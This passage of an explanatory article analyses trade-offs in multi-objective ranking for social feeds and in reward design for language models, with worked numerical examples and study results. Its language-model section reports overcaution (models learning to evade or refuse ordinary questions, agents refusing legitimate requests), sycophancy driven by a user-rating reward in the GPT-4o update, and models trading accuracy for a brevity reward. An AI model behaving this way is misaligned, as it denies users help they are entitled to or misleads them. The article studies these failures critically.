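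Variety also falls when creators leave a platform. Hron and colleagues describe earlier work by Mladenov and colleagues (2020) in which creators leave if too few people see their posts. In an invented example, ten of 100 users rate a niche creator's posts at 1.0 and a popular creator's at 0.8. The other 90 rate them at 0.7 and 0.8. The niche creator needs 15 viewers to continue. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the niche creator gets only ten viewers and leaves, and total satisfaction falls from 82 to 80. If it also shows the niche posts to five of the other users, the creator stays and the total is 81.5. Guaranteeing some reach can therefore preserve variety while reducing immediate satisfaction only slightly. If a safety demotion then took away even one of the niche creator's 15 viewers, the creator would leave anyway.

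A feed ranked only for engagement may not be varied either. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that such systems favour creators who are already popular, which makes it harder for new ones to gain attention. It also says that repeatedly matching posts to a user's preferences can narrow what that user sees. A fair test would therefore compare a safety-weighted feed with a real engagement feed.

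### When clickbait becomes more expensive

Creators can attract attention with quality or with tricks such as sensational headlines. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) show that quality can fall when a platform makes the tricks harder to use.

In their main example, a post's engagement is its quality plus its tricks. Each unit of quality uses 1 unit of the creator's budget, and each unit of tricks uses γ, which is less than 1. Users dislike tricks and ignore a post if its quality does not make up for them. In the simplest case, quality must at least equal tricks. A creator with a budget of 1 then gets the most engagement from equal amounts of both, so each is 1/(1 + γ). Quality is therefore 1 when γ is 0 but only 0.67 when γ is 0.5, because the tricks the creator needs to compete use up the rest of the budget.

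Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users tolerate tricks equally, the average quality of the content they consume falls as tricks take creators more effort. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas so that creators waste less effort working out how to exploit them.

Penalising clickbait need not lower quality, because a ranking penalty reduces the reward for tricks instead of making them harder to produce. Suppose the ranking score becomes quality + (1 − λ) × tricks, with γ still at 0.5. When λ is below 0.5, the creator uses the same mixture as before. When λ is above 0.5, tricks bring less per unit of effort than quality does, so the creator drops them and quality rises from 0.67 to 1. The penalty works only if the platform can tell tricks from quality.

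It may be difficult to demote posts that use tricks to attract engagement without also demoting good ones if tricks and quality occur together. In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, they rise together because a creator who uses more tricks needs more quality to keep users. The researchers looked for the same pattern in tweets that 1,730 people had rated, using the author's anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. If the pattern is real, demoting the angriest tweets would also demote some of the best. But the correlations are weak, and likes are a poor proxy for quality because people may like a tweet for its anger.

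*CHASE* (2026), a more recent simulation, followed how creators adapt over time. For 20 rounds, one language model ranked documents and another rewrote them to rank higher. The ranker never changed, but what the ranking rewarded drifted away from quality as judged by a third model. The effects varied substantially between six subject areas. The simulation imitates AI search, not a social feed, so it mainly shows that a fixed formula can have changing effects once creators respond to it.

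### Facebook's reduction of political content

The largest real case is Facebook's decision to show less politics. In February 2021, Meta announced tests of the change, saying that people did not want politics to take over their feeds (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). For political posts, Facebook put less weight on predicted comments and shares and more on predicted negative feedback. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022, and from April 2023 it also tried to avoid showing several political posts in a row. Meta reversed the policy in January 2025.

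In this case the platform demoted a contested topic rather than penalising harmful content in general, so it can show what happens when a platform demotes politics, but not whether an ordinary safety score would also demote it. The category was also vague. Columbia Journalism Review asked whether "political news" included posts about climate change or abortion.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares the Facebook pages of 40 American news organisations with 21 other pages, including those of sports leagues, shops and streaming services. Reactions to news posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. The news organisations had not posted less, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly stable, so a change in Facebook's ranking is the most likely cause.

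However, the 78% fall is measured from a high point. Reactions averaged about 2,400 per post between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included the pandemic and a presidential election, and about 520 at their lowest. Measured from the roughly 1,550 reactions per post before April 2020, the fall is about two thirds. Reactions are also only a proxy for how many people saw a post.

Low-quality news outlets lost the most, and all outlets drew similar numbers of reactions while the policy was in force. When Meta ended the policy, reactions recovered for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones. Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether the ranking or the dramatic political news of early 2025 caused this.

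Italian data suggest that the political content left in the feed was not necessarily mild. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, studied 2.5 million Facebook posts by politicians and by pages he classes as extremist, many of them hostile to institutions and sceptical of vaccines. The table compares the months before the policy reached Italy in September 2021 with the period from January 2023 to March 2025.

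| Accounts | Views per post, before | Views per post, later | Weekly views, before | Weekly views, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members of parliament | 53,400 | 14,900 | 127.5 million | 25.1 million |
| Members first elected in 2022 | 27,500 | 13,400 | 36.3 million | 18.5 million |
| Other prominent politicians | 84,700 | 36,200 | 167.3 million | 42.2 million |
| Extremist pages | 12,500 | 9,500 | 43.4 million | 49.3 million |

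The extremist pages got somewhat fewer views per post but posted about 60% more often, so their total views rose. Their share of all views in the table grew from about 12% to 36%. Politicians as a whole lost most of their audience, and views per post for re-elected members later recovered to only 65% of the original level.

Total exposure to these accounts fell by almost two thirds, but a much larger share of what remained came from the fringe. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that safety-weighted feeds converge on bland content. The policy may not have caused the extremist pages to post more, because they posted even more after it ended. The study is a working paper without a comparison group of non-political pages, and it did not rate the intensity of individual posts.

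Instagram introduced a similar limit on recommending political posts. Fortune (2024) reported on a study of five accounts whose reach per post fell by an estimated 65% in ten weeks. The direction matches the Facebook results, but five accounts are too few to show how large the effect was overall.

### How far the evidence goes

A randomised experiment during the 2020 US election gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut political content by nearly 20%, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants also knew less about the news, and their political polarisation did not change significantly. A measure against viral posts therefore removed useful political information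 along with unreliable content, as the selection mechanism predicts. But the experiment removed all reshares, so it did not test a harm score.

These studies show that ranking changes can greatly reduce how much people see of a contested topic, but they provide much less evidence about variety. Meta estimated that politics made up about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook, so removing all of it would change the average feed's mix of topics by only about three percentage points. The change would be much larger for people who followed politics closely.

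None of these studies directly measures whether feeds converge on bland content, because none tracks intensity, contested topics and variety together as a safety weight rises. They also don't show whether creators censored themselves, since counting posts can show that politicians posted less, but not what they chose to leave out of the posts they wrote.

It would be difficult to test directly whether safety weighting makes feeds bland. Hron and colleagues point out that a platform can't easily assign creators to different versions of a feed, because each creator's posts reach users in every group, and that creators take time to adapt. A platform could instead change the safety weight in only some language communities, then track what people post and what they see for many months. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to feed experiments, recommends considering what users saw in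 place of demoted posts. Toxicity could fall by the same amount whether a feed replaced abuse with investigative reporting or with dog photos.

### Bridging and disagreement

The dispute over blandness is sharpest for bridging, because bridging explicitly rewards agreement or understanding across groups. Aviv Ovadya proposed it as an alternative to engagement ranking in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). He asks readers to imagine a Facebook that rewarded posts for positive interactions across diverse audiences, "including around divisive topics". On this view, a good bridging post deals with a disagreement in a way both sides can respect, so a feed full of dog photos would mean the system was measuring bridging badly. Proponents accept that a crude version could promote such photos.

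Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, agrees that engagement ranking is bad for democracy but fears that optimising a bridging score too strongly could soften debate and silence some dissenting views. He asks whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news to be heard. He also argues that people who deliberate face to face leave with opinions they can defend, whereas users of a bridging feed see only the results of an unexplained calculation.

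His objection concerns what could happen and isn't evidence that it has. It is strongest against a feed that ranks posts only by broad approval. A post making a proposal that nine in ten people reject would rank badly there, even if most people would later accept the proposal. If bridging is only one term in a weighted sum, such a post can still rank well through its other scores, particularly among people interested in the subject.

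Some designs are meant to keep disagreement visible. *Community by Design* (2025) proposes classifying each post as bridging or divisive and linking divisive posts to content that balances them. The 15% minimum in Diverse Approval is a simpler way to protect political subjects. Neither resolves Clyde's question about climate news, because a feed can contain many posts about climate change and still favour the mildest ones. To check for that, a platform would have to compare the posts it promotes with the ones it passes over on the same subject.

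## Helpfulness, harmlessness and other combined rewards in language models

Training a language model on several objectives changes what it writes, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. The model may learn to decline a question, flatter the person asking or stop reasoning too soon, because such an answer has the best total score.

### Training on several rewards

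After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some rewards come from a simple rule, such as checking whether the final answer to a sum is right. Others come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between four and 16. Each answer gets a total reward, which is the weighted sum of its separate rewards. The method then calculates

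advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group has the same total, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is common on hard problems. When Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters (3B) on mathematics, all six of its answers were wrong for 56% of the prompts.

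### Helpful, harmless and evasive

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that avoids the question is nearly always harmless, and the model learned to evade sensitive questions. In a second paper that year, *Constitutional AI*, they tried to train a model that would explain its objections instead.

An evasive answer can earn the highest combined reward. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry, and the model can give full instructions, a general overview or a bare refusal.

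| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, safety weight 1 | Sum, safety weight 10 | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.54 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

The overview has the highest sum when the safety weight is between 0.8 and 6. Above 6, refusing has the highest sum, even though the overview is almost as safe and much more useful to a worried car owner.

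According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI had traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent, so the wording of a request mattered a great deal. Its o3 model worked out the details of an ignition circuit when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

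OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting responses safe completions. When asked the engineering version of the ignition question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data.

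To isolate the effect of the training method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Outside reviewers compared the two on prompts about illicit behaviour, and also compared o3 with GPT-5.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
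| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. It shows that a model can become more helpful on these prompts without becoming less safe. The one exception in OpenAI's automated grading was that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

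The results are less informative about needless refusals. Automated helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point just by including such advice when it refuses. On harmless prompts, where refusing is clearly a mistake, the matched models differed only slightly.

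Multiplying the two scores also does not guarantee a safe answer. In the car example, suppose the model cannot write a good overview, and a refusal with advice on protecting a car scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The refusal's reward is 0.30, which is lower than the 0.40 for the full instructions. The product rules out only answers with a safety score of zero, which OpenAI gives to severe or definite violations.

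Researchers are still looking for alternatives to the bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal-centred safety training as shallow and brittle, and proposes adjusting a model while it runs so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive suggestions. Refusals are also a problem in agents, which act on a user's behalf. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can avoid malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page by refusing legitimate requests too.

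### The GPT-4o update

A reward based on users' reactions can cause the opposite problem by making a model too eager to please. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. As the first section explained, the company thinks a new reward based on users' ratings helped weaken the main reward.

Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. In this invented example, the main reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the rating is added to the main reward with a weight below 0.5, the candid answer has the higher total. With a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer does, even though the main reward still favours the candid one.

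Normalisation can add to this effect. If a second reward varies as much as the first and is unrelated to it, the standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of 1.41. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so each point of the original reward then has 71% of its former influence on the advantage. OpenAI's post-mortems do not give the formula the company used, so this may not have happened with GPT-4o.

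The post-mortems do establish that OpenAI added this reward and that the model became more sycophantic. They also show how the update passed review. The standard evaluations, which did not cover sycophancy, and small A/B tests with users both gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

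The role of the new reward is less certain. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the change. That is plausible, but the update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data. Measuring the reward's effect would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it, and the posts include no such comparison.

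OpenAI responded mainly by changing its launch process rather than its reward formula. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. These changes should catch a repeat of the same problem, but a test for sycophancy will not reveal a side effect that nobody has thought of.

### Format and correctness

Mathematics and coding tasks are easier to study because a program can check the answers. Researchers often give one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format, such as putting the answer on its own line. The format is usually easier to learn. In an extreme case, Han and colleagues gave a 0.5B model 0.1 points for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 point for a correct answer. The model followed the format reliably within 40 training steps, but then stopped improving. It almost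 never found a correct answer, so nearly all its answers earned the same reward.

Models do not always learn the easier reward first. In *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to call software tools stopped improving much in correctness after 25 to 30 steps, when its format score had only begun to rise. One likely reason is that the correctness reward had a larger scale, from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1.

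Normalising the sum can also give an answer the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *GDPO* with two answers and two rewards of one point each. If answer A has the right format and answer B earns nothing, the totals are 1 and 0. A is 0.5 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.71, so A's advantage is 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71. If A is also correct, the totals are 2 and 0. A's distance from the average and the standard deviation both double, so A's advantage is still 0.71.

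Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds up the results.

| Answer A earns | Answer B earns | A's advantage under GRPO | A's advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Format and correctness | Nothing | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Format | Correctness | 0 | 0 |

GDPO distinguishes the first two cases, but the model learns nothing from the third under either method, because the advantages for format and correctness cancel. With equal weights, GDPO also doesn't help when two of three answers earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second, because the normalised scores again cancel, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does help in this case.

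The results for GDPO are mixed. The table shows average accuracy in percent on tool-calling and coding benchmarks, including tests by two other teams that were proposing their own methods.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Tool calling, 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 | He and colleagues |
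| Tool calling, 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 | He and colleagues |
| Coding, 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 | Hu and colleagues |
| Coding, 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| Coding, 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| Coding, 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 | Hu and colleagues |

The two tool-calling tests used different versions of the benchmark, so results can only be compared within each row. GDPO was clearly ahead in its developers' own tests, but the other teams found it better in some cases and level or slightly worse in others.

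He and colleagues identify a possible reason. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between its answers' scores on that reward are mostly noise. Normalising each reward separately enlarges these differences until they count as much as the differences in a reward the model is still learning.

In an invented example, a model writes 16 answers. Eight are correct, but one of those has the wrong format. The other eight are wrong but have the right format. The last column of the table uses a method from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, which multiplies the weight of each reward by

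(1 − s)^γ

where s is how close the average reward is to its maximum and γ sets the strength of the discount. Here s is 15/16 for format and 1/2 for correctness. With γ at 0.75, the weight on format falls to 0.125 and the weight on correctness to 0.59.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format (7 answers) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Correct, wrong format (1 answer) | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.11 |
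| Wrong, right format (8 answers) | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.54 |

GRPO treats a correct answer in the wrong format the same as a wrong answer in the right format. GDPO discourages the correct answer almost four times as strongly as the wrong one, because only one answer in 16 has the wrong format and GDPO penalises rare mistakes more. With the discount, training slightly encourages the correct answer and discourages the wrong ones.

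Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on five mathematics benchmarks in each of three set-ups. Their method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although in ten of them more of its answers went over the length limit. Each set-up used a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. SAW, the method of He and colleagues, instead gives more weight to rewards that vary widely relative to their average. Adding it to either GRPO or GDPO improved tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

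*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play characters, with rewards for basic dialogue, knowledge of the character and style. These rewards can conflict, because a long answer in bullet points may show plenty of knowledge but sound nothing like the character. If three answers each earn a different two of the three rewards, their totals are equal, so GRPO treats them as equally good. At each step, MOA therefore focuses on the reward that has risen furthest above its recent trend, whereas some other methods favour the one that is lagging behind. It ignores answers that have a high total but do badly on the reward it is focusing on.

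MOA and SAW can thus have opposite effects. MOA builds on whatever the model is currently learning fastest, while SAW shifts effort away from a reward once the model has learned it. The published results do not show which is better, because the two teams used different tasks and role-play has no objectively correct answer.

Hu and colleagues keep the summed reward but divide it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with a large scale does not dominate the divisor. They trained coding models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing all the tests and speed. Average accuracy was between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. The method still divides the totals for all answers to a prompt by the same number, so it changes how much the model learns from each prompt but not how that prompt's answers rank.

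Adding a reward can also have little effect on the other objectives. Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, to rewards for passing tests and keeping answers short. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors on one benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66%. On another benchmark the pass rate fell by three percentage points, so the effect depends on the problems.

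### Short answers and hard problems

Models that reason at length before answering are expensive to run, so developers often add a reward for brevity. This reward can be harmless on easy problems, where much of the reasoning is unnecessary, but a model may need all of its reasoning on a hard problem.

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and staying below a length limit earns another w points. Suppose also that a model solves a hard problem 50% of the time if it reasons at length, but only 10% of the time if it stays below the limit. A long answer then earns 0.5 points on average and a short one earns 0.1 + w, so the short answer earns more whenever w is above 0.4. At w = 1, the model earns more by giving up on the hard problem and answering briefly. The two rewards do not conflict on an easy problem that the model can solve within the limit.

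Experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this account. They trained several models to answer correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table shows results for a 7B version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, a broad set of competition problems, and on AIME, which is much harder. In the last two rows, the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

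| Training | MATH accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward | 94.1% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward | 93.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 93.2% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 93.9% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training for brevity hardly affected accuracy on MATH but lowered it on AIME, so testing only on MATH would have missed the drop. A 4B model from another family had an even larger drop on AIME, from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO, while its MATH accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence, but the larger drops are stronger evidence.

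Reducing the weight on the length reward was not a reliable fix. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, about as many answers exceeded the limit as at a weight of 1. On AIME, the number of answers over the limit clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. Similarly, nothing changes in the invented example until w falls below 0.4.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct worked better. In the example, the short answer then gets an average reward of 0.1 × (1 + w) and the long one still gets 0.5, so the long answer scores higher for any w below 4. Like the safe-completion reward, this formula multiplies the objectives, so an answer that fails on the more important one gets no reward for the other. Lowering the weight under this rule also had a steadier effect, gradually allowing more long answers.

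In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the full reward for length only to answers of up to 1,024 tokens and none to answers over 2,048. They used the same 7B model and capped answers at 4,096 tokens.

| Training | AIME | MATH500 | Average of four benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 8.3% | 59.6% | 33.2% | 834 |
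| GDPO | 22.2% | 70.9% | 42.6% | 487 |
| GDPO with discount | 28.3% | 77.0% | 49.9% | 856 |

With GRPO, accuracy on the hardest problems fell sharply, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, stayed about the same. The size of the drop is doubtful because the starting accuracy of 50% looks too high. Liu and colleagues found that more than 85% of this model's AIME answers were longer than 4,000 tokens, so a 4,096-token limit should have cut most of them off, unless a different prompt made them much shorter.

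The comparison between the trained models does not depend on that figure. GRPO and the discounted method produced answers of nearly the same length, but their average accuracy differed by almost 17 points. Much of the damage to accuracy under GRPO therefore came from how it combined the rewards rather than from brevity itself.

Neither table includes a model trained for correctness alone. Such training might have improved AIME scores, in which case the length reward lowered accuracy by more than the tables show. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may need fewer tokens for the same problems.

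### Do the answers become more alike?

Any reward that consistently prefers one kind of answer will make a model's answers more alike. With the usual penalty for straying from earlier behaviour, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

earlier probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model has four equally likely ways to begin a poem, with invented rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 0.1, their shares become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. By the measure used earlier for topics in a feed, the effective number of openings falls from 4 to 2.1, although the rewards are not very different.

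Adding a second reward can strengthen this effect or cancel it, and variety falls most when the two rewards agree. If the second reward gives the openings the same scores as the first, the effective number falls to 1.3. If it gives them the same scores in reverse order, every opening has the same total and all four remain equally likely.

Different models can also become more alike if their developers reward the same things. For example, a second model might initially use the favourite opening only 10% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. The two models would choose the same opening 25% of the time before training and 36% of the time after training on the same reward.

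The experiments with real models offer only indirect evidence about preference training, because Han and colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people preferred. Their results still allow a rough check. They took eight answers to each problem in MATH500 and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote. If all eight answers were always the same, voting would make no difference to accuracy.

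| Model | Gain from voting, before training | With GRPO | With COPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.8 points | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 7B | 3.7 points | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |

Voting helped less after training in every case. This suggests that the answers had become more alike, though the gain can also shrink because the model solves more problems. In mathematics, agreement is welcome if the shared answer is right, and the model can still word its solutions differently. COPO, the method Han and colleagues propose, produced the smallest gain from voting in the 3B model, but the model's word choice stayed less predictable than with GRPO.

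Variety matters more in role-play, where many answers can be good. Liao and colleagues found that their model produced little variety after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Making its choice of words more random hardly increased it. So some of the sameness can be present before any reward is applied, and a study that attributes all of it to preference training would overstate the effect of that training.

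They increased variety by having the model think in character before it replied and by mixing in answers from a stronger commercial model during training. If many developers train on answers from the same few commercial models, their models may become more alike, even as each one's answers become more varied.

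## How to locate the trade-off point for a given context

A reward for brevity hardly changed a language model's accuracy on MATH but lowered it on the harder AIME problems, so a weight that suits one set of problems may be wrong for another. The same is true of feeds and predictive models. The right weight depends on which options are available, how people respond to them and how much harm there is to prevent, so a team has to find it by experiment:

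1. Change the weights together, because testing one weight at a time cannot reveal interactions.
2. Measure quantities outside the objectives, because that is where side effects occur.
3. Discard every setting that another setting dominates. The rest are an estimate of the Pareto front, which shows what each gain costs.
4. Choose a point on the front by setting a limit, by finding the bend where further gains become expensive, or by asking people what they would give up.
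5. Repeat the search in each context and again later, because the front and the amount of harm both change.

### Changing the weights together

In an invented example, a platform considers giving predicted comments less weight and adding a quality score. Reducing the comment weight alone lowers user satisfaction by 1 point, because the feed fills with posts that people have little to say about. Adding the quality score alone has no effect, because predicted comments outweigh it. A team that tested the changes only separately would reject both, even though together they raise satisfaction by 3 points.

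A factorial experiment runs every combination, here four versions of the feed, so it would find the improvement. *interaction effects* (2022), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that testing several factors at once can also be efficient, because it narrows down which ones need closer study. Every user helps measure both changes. With four groups of equal size, though, the interaction's standard error is twice that of either change's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many users.

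Five changes, each on or off, make 32 versions. A fractional factorial experiment runs a carefully chosen half of them. It can estimate the five average effects and all ten interactions between pairs if interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

Such an experiment is often impractical to plan when separate teams launch tests at different times and on different parts of a product. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn recovers much of the same information afterwards. LinkedIn assigns users to each test independently, so some users get both changes, some get one and some get neither. The method groups users by which tests they encountered, compares the combinations of changes within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size.

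In one case, LinkedIn tested new content for a subscription offer and new designs for the page around it. The table shows the effect on the conversion rate, relative to the old content and design.

| Version | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|
| Best new content, old design | +62.3% |
| Old content, best new design | +48.6% |
| Best new content, best new design | +96.0% |

When the redesign was analysed alone, it seemed to raise conversions by 26.2%, averaged over all the versions of the content that users saw. The joint results imply that it raised them by 48.6% with the old content but by only about 21% with the best new content (1.96 / 1.623 = 1.21). These effect sizes are only indicative, because Hosseini transformed the metric to keep the real one confidential.

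LinkedIn launched both changes. The separate tests had already favoured the same content and design, so the joint analysis corrected the size of the effects but would not have changed the choice. Hosseini reports that the method changed or informed a decision in 80–85% of about 50 documented analyses, but this figure does not measure how often the decision would otherwise have been wrong.

The method assumes that one test does not affect who encounters another. Two LinkedIn notification tests broke this assumption, because the change in the first raised the share of users who encountered the second from 4% to 21%. A ranking weight that brings people back to a feed more often could cause the same problem.

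### How often do simultaneous tests interact?

Microsoft checked hundreds of simultaneous tests and found hardly any interactions. It says researchers at Meta did not find them to be a serious problem either, and Hosseini agrees that most are small. But they do occur on large platforms. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from three overlapping tests on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, where earlier work had found interactions. Three tests cannot show how common the problem is.

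Microsoft's reassurance also depends on the decision being made. Microsoft runs most of its tests to decide whether to release a feature, so it rarely matters whether the effect is 10% or 11%. The size of an effect matters more when a team chooses a weight, because the team has to compare a gain in safety with a loss of engagement. *Synthesizing Evidence* also warns that a statistically insignificant effect is not necessarily zero.

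Keeping tests apart would not solve the problem, because users will eventually get every change the platform adopts. According to lukasvermeer.nl, overlapping tests are a powerful way to discover conflicts between changes, and the conflict does more harm to users than the statistical interaction it causes.

### Bayesian optimisation

Ranking weights are numbers rather than switches, so the combinations multiply quickly. Four values for each of five weights make 1,024 settings, far too many to test on users. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests by using the results so far to choose the next setting. It fits a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted outcome μ and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty. A common rule then tests the setting with the highest expected improvement on the best result so far, b:

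(μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

In an invented example, the best setting so far scores 1.0. The model predicts 1.1 for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.9 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.15 for B, so the method tests B. B will probably score below the current best, but it is more likely than A to score far above it.

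A constraint can change which option the method tests first. If A has a 95% chance of keeping the loss of sessions within an agreed limit and B has a 60% chance, the method multiplies each option's score by its probability. This gives 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B, so it tests A first.

Karl and colleagues explain that Bayesian optimisation can also propose several settings at once. A platform can then try them on separate groups of users at the same time. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the best settings found so far, usually need more trials.

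The statistical model's predictions normally rely on similar settings having similar outcomes, so they are unreliable where a dent in the Pareto front makes a small change in settings produce a large change in outcome.

### Choosing λ for a predictive model

The same procedure works for the complexity penalty, with new data sources in place of new countries. In the earlier bird example, every λ between 0.25 and about 5.6 selected the robust model. That range spans a factor of 22, so trying values a factor of ten apart would include at least one that works.

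Recognising the trade-off point is harder, because the winning model at λ = 0.1 used clues specific to the training reserves and so might also score best on unused photographs from those reserves. The team should compare accuracy for each λ on photographs from a reserve that was not in the training data, and keep photographs from yet another reserve for a final check. Karl and colleagues warn that using test data during the search makes the chosen model look better than it is.

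### Measuring what the score leaves out

To catch side effects in a feed, a team can record which posts replace the demoted ones, how the mix of subjects changes and whether any group of users has a worse experience. For a language model, sycophancy, needless refusals and accuracy on hard problems are also worth measuring. A list of measurements covers only the effects somebody has thought of, so people should also read a random sample of the output without knowing which setting produced it.

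Measuring more quantities produces more false alarms. If a change affects nothing, testing 100 independent quantities at the 5% level will still flag about five of them on average. Repeating the test on new users and keeping only the effects that are significant again in the same direction reduces this to about one false alarm for every eight such changes. Important side effects are worth retesting even when the first result falls just short of significance.

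### Two countries

In another invented example, a platform tests three penalties on posts it predicts are harmful. The penalties have the same percentage effects everywhere, but out of every 10,000 views, harmful posts account for 10 in country A and 100 in country B.

| Penalty | Cut in harmful views | Loss of sessions | Harmful views avoided per 10,000 in A | Harmful views avoided per 10,000 in B |
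|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.3% | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.2% | 3.4 | 34 |

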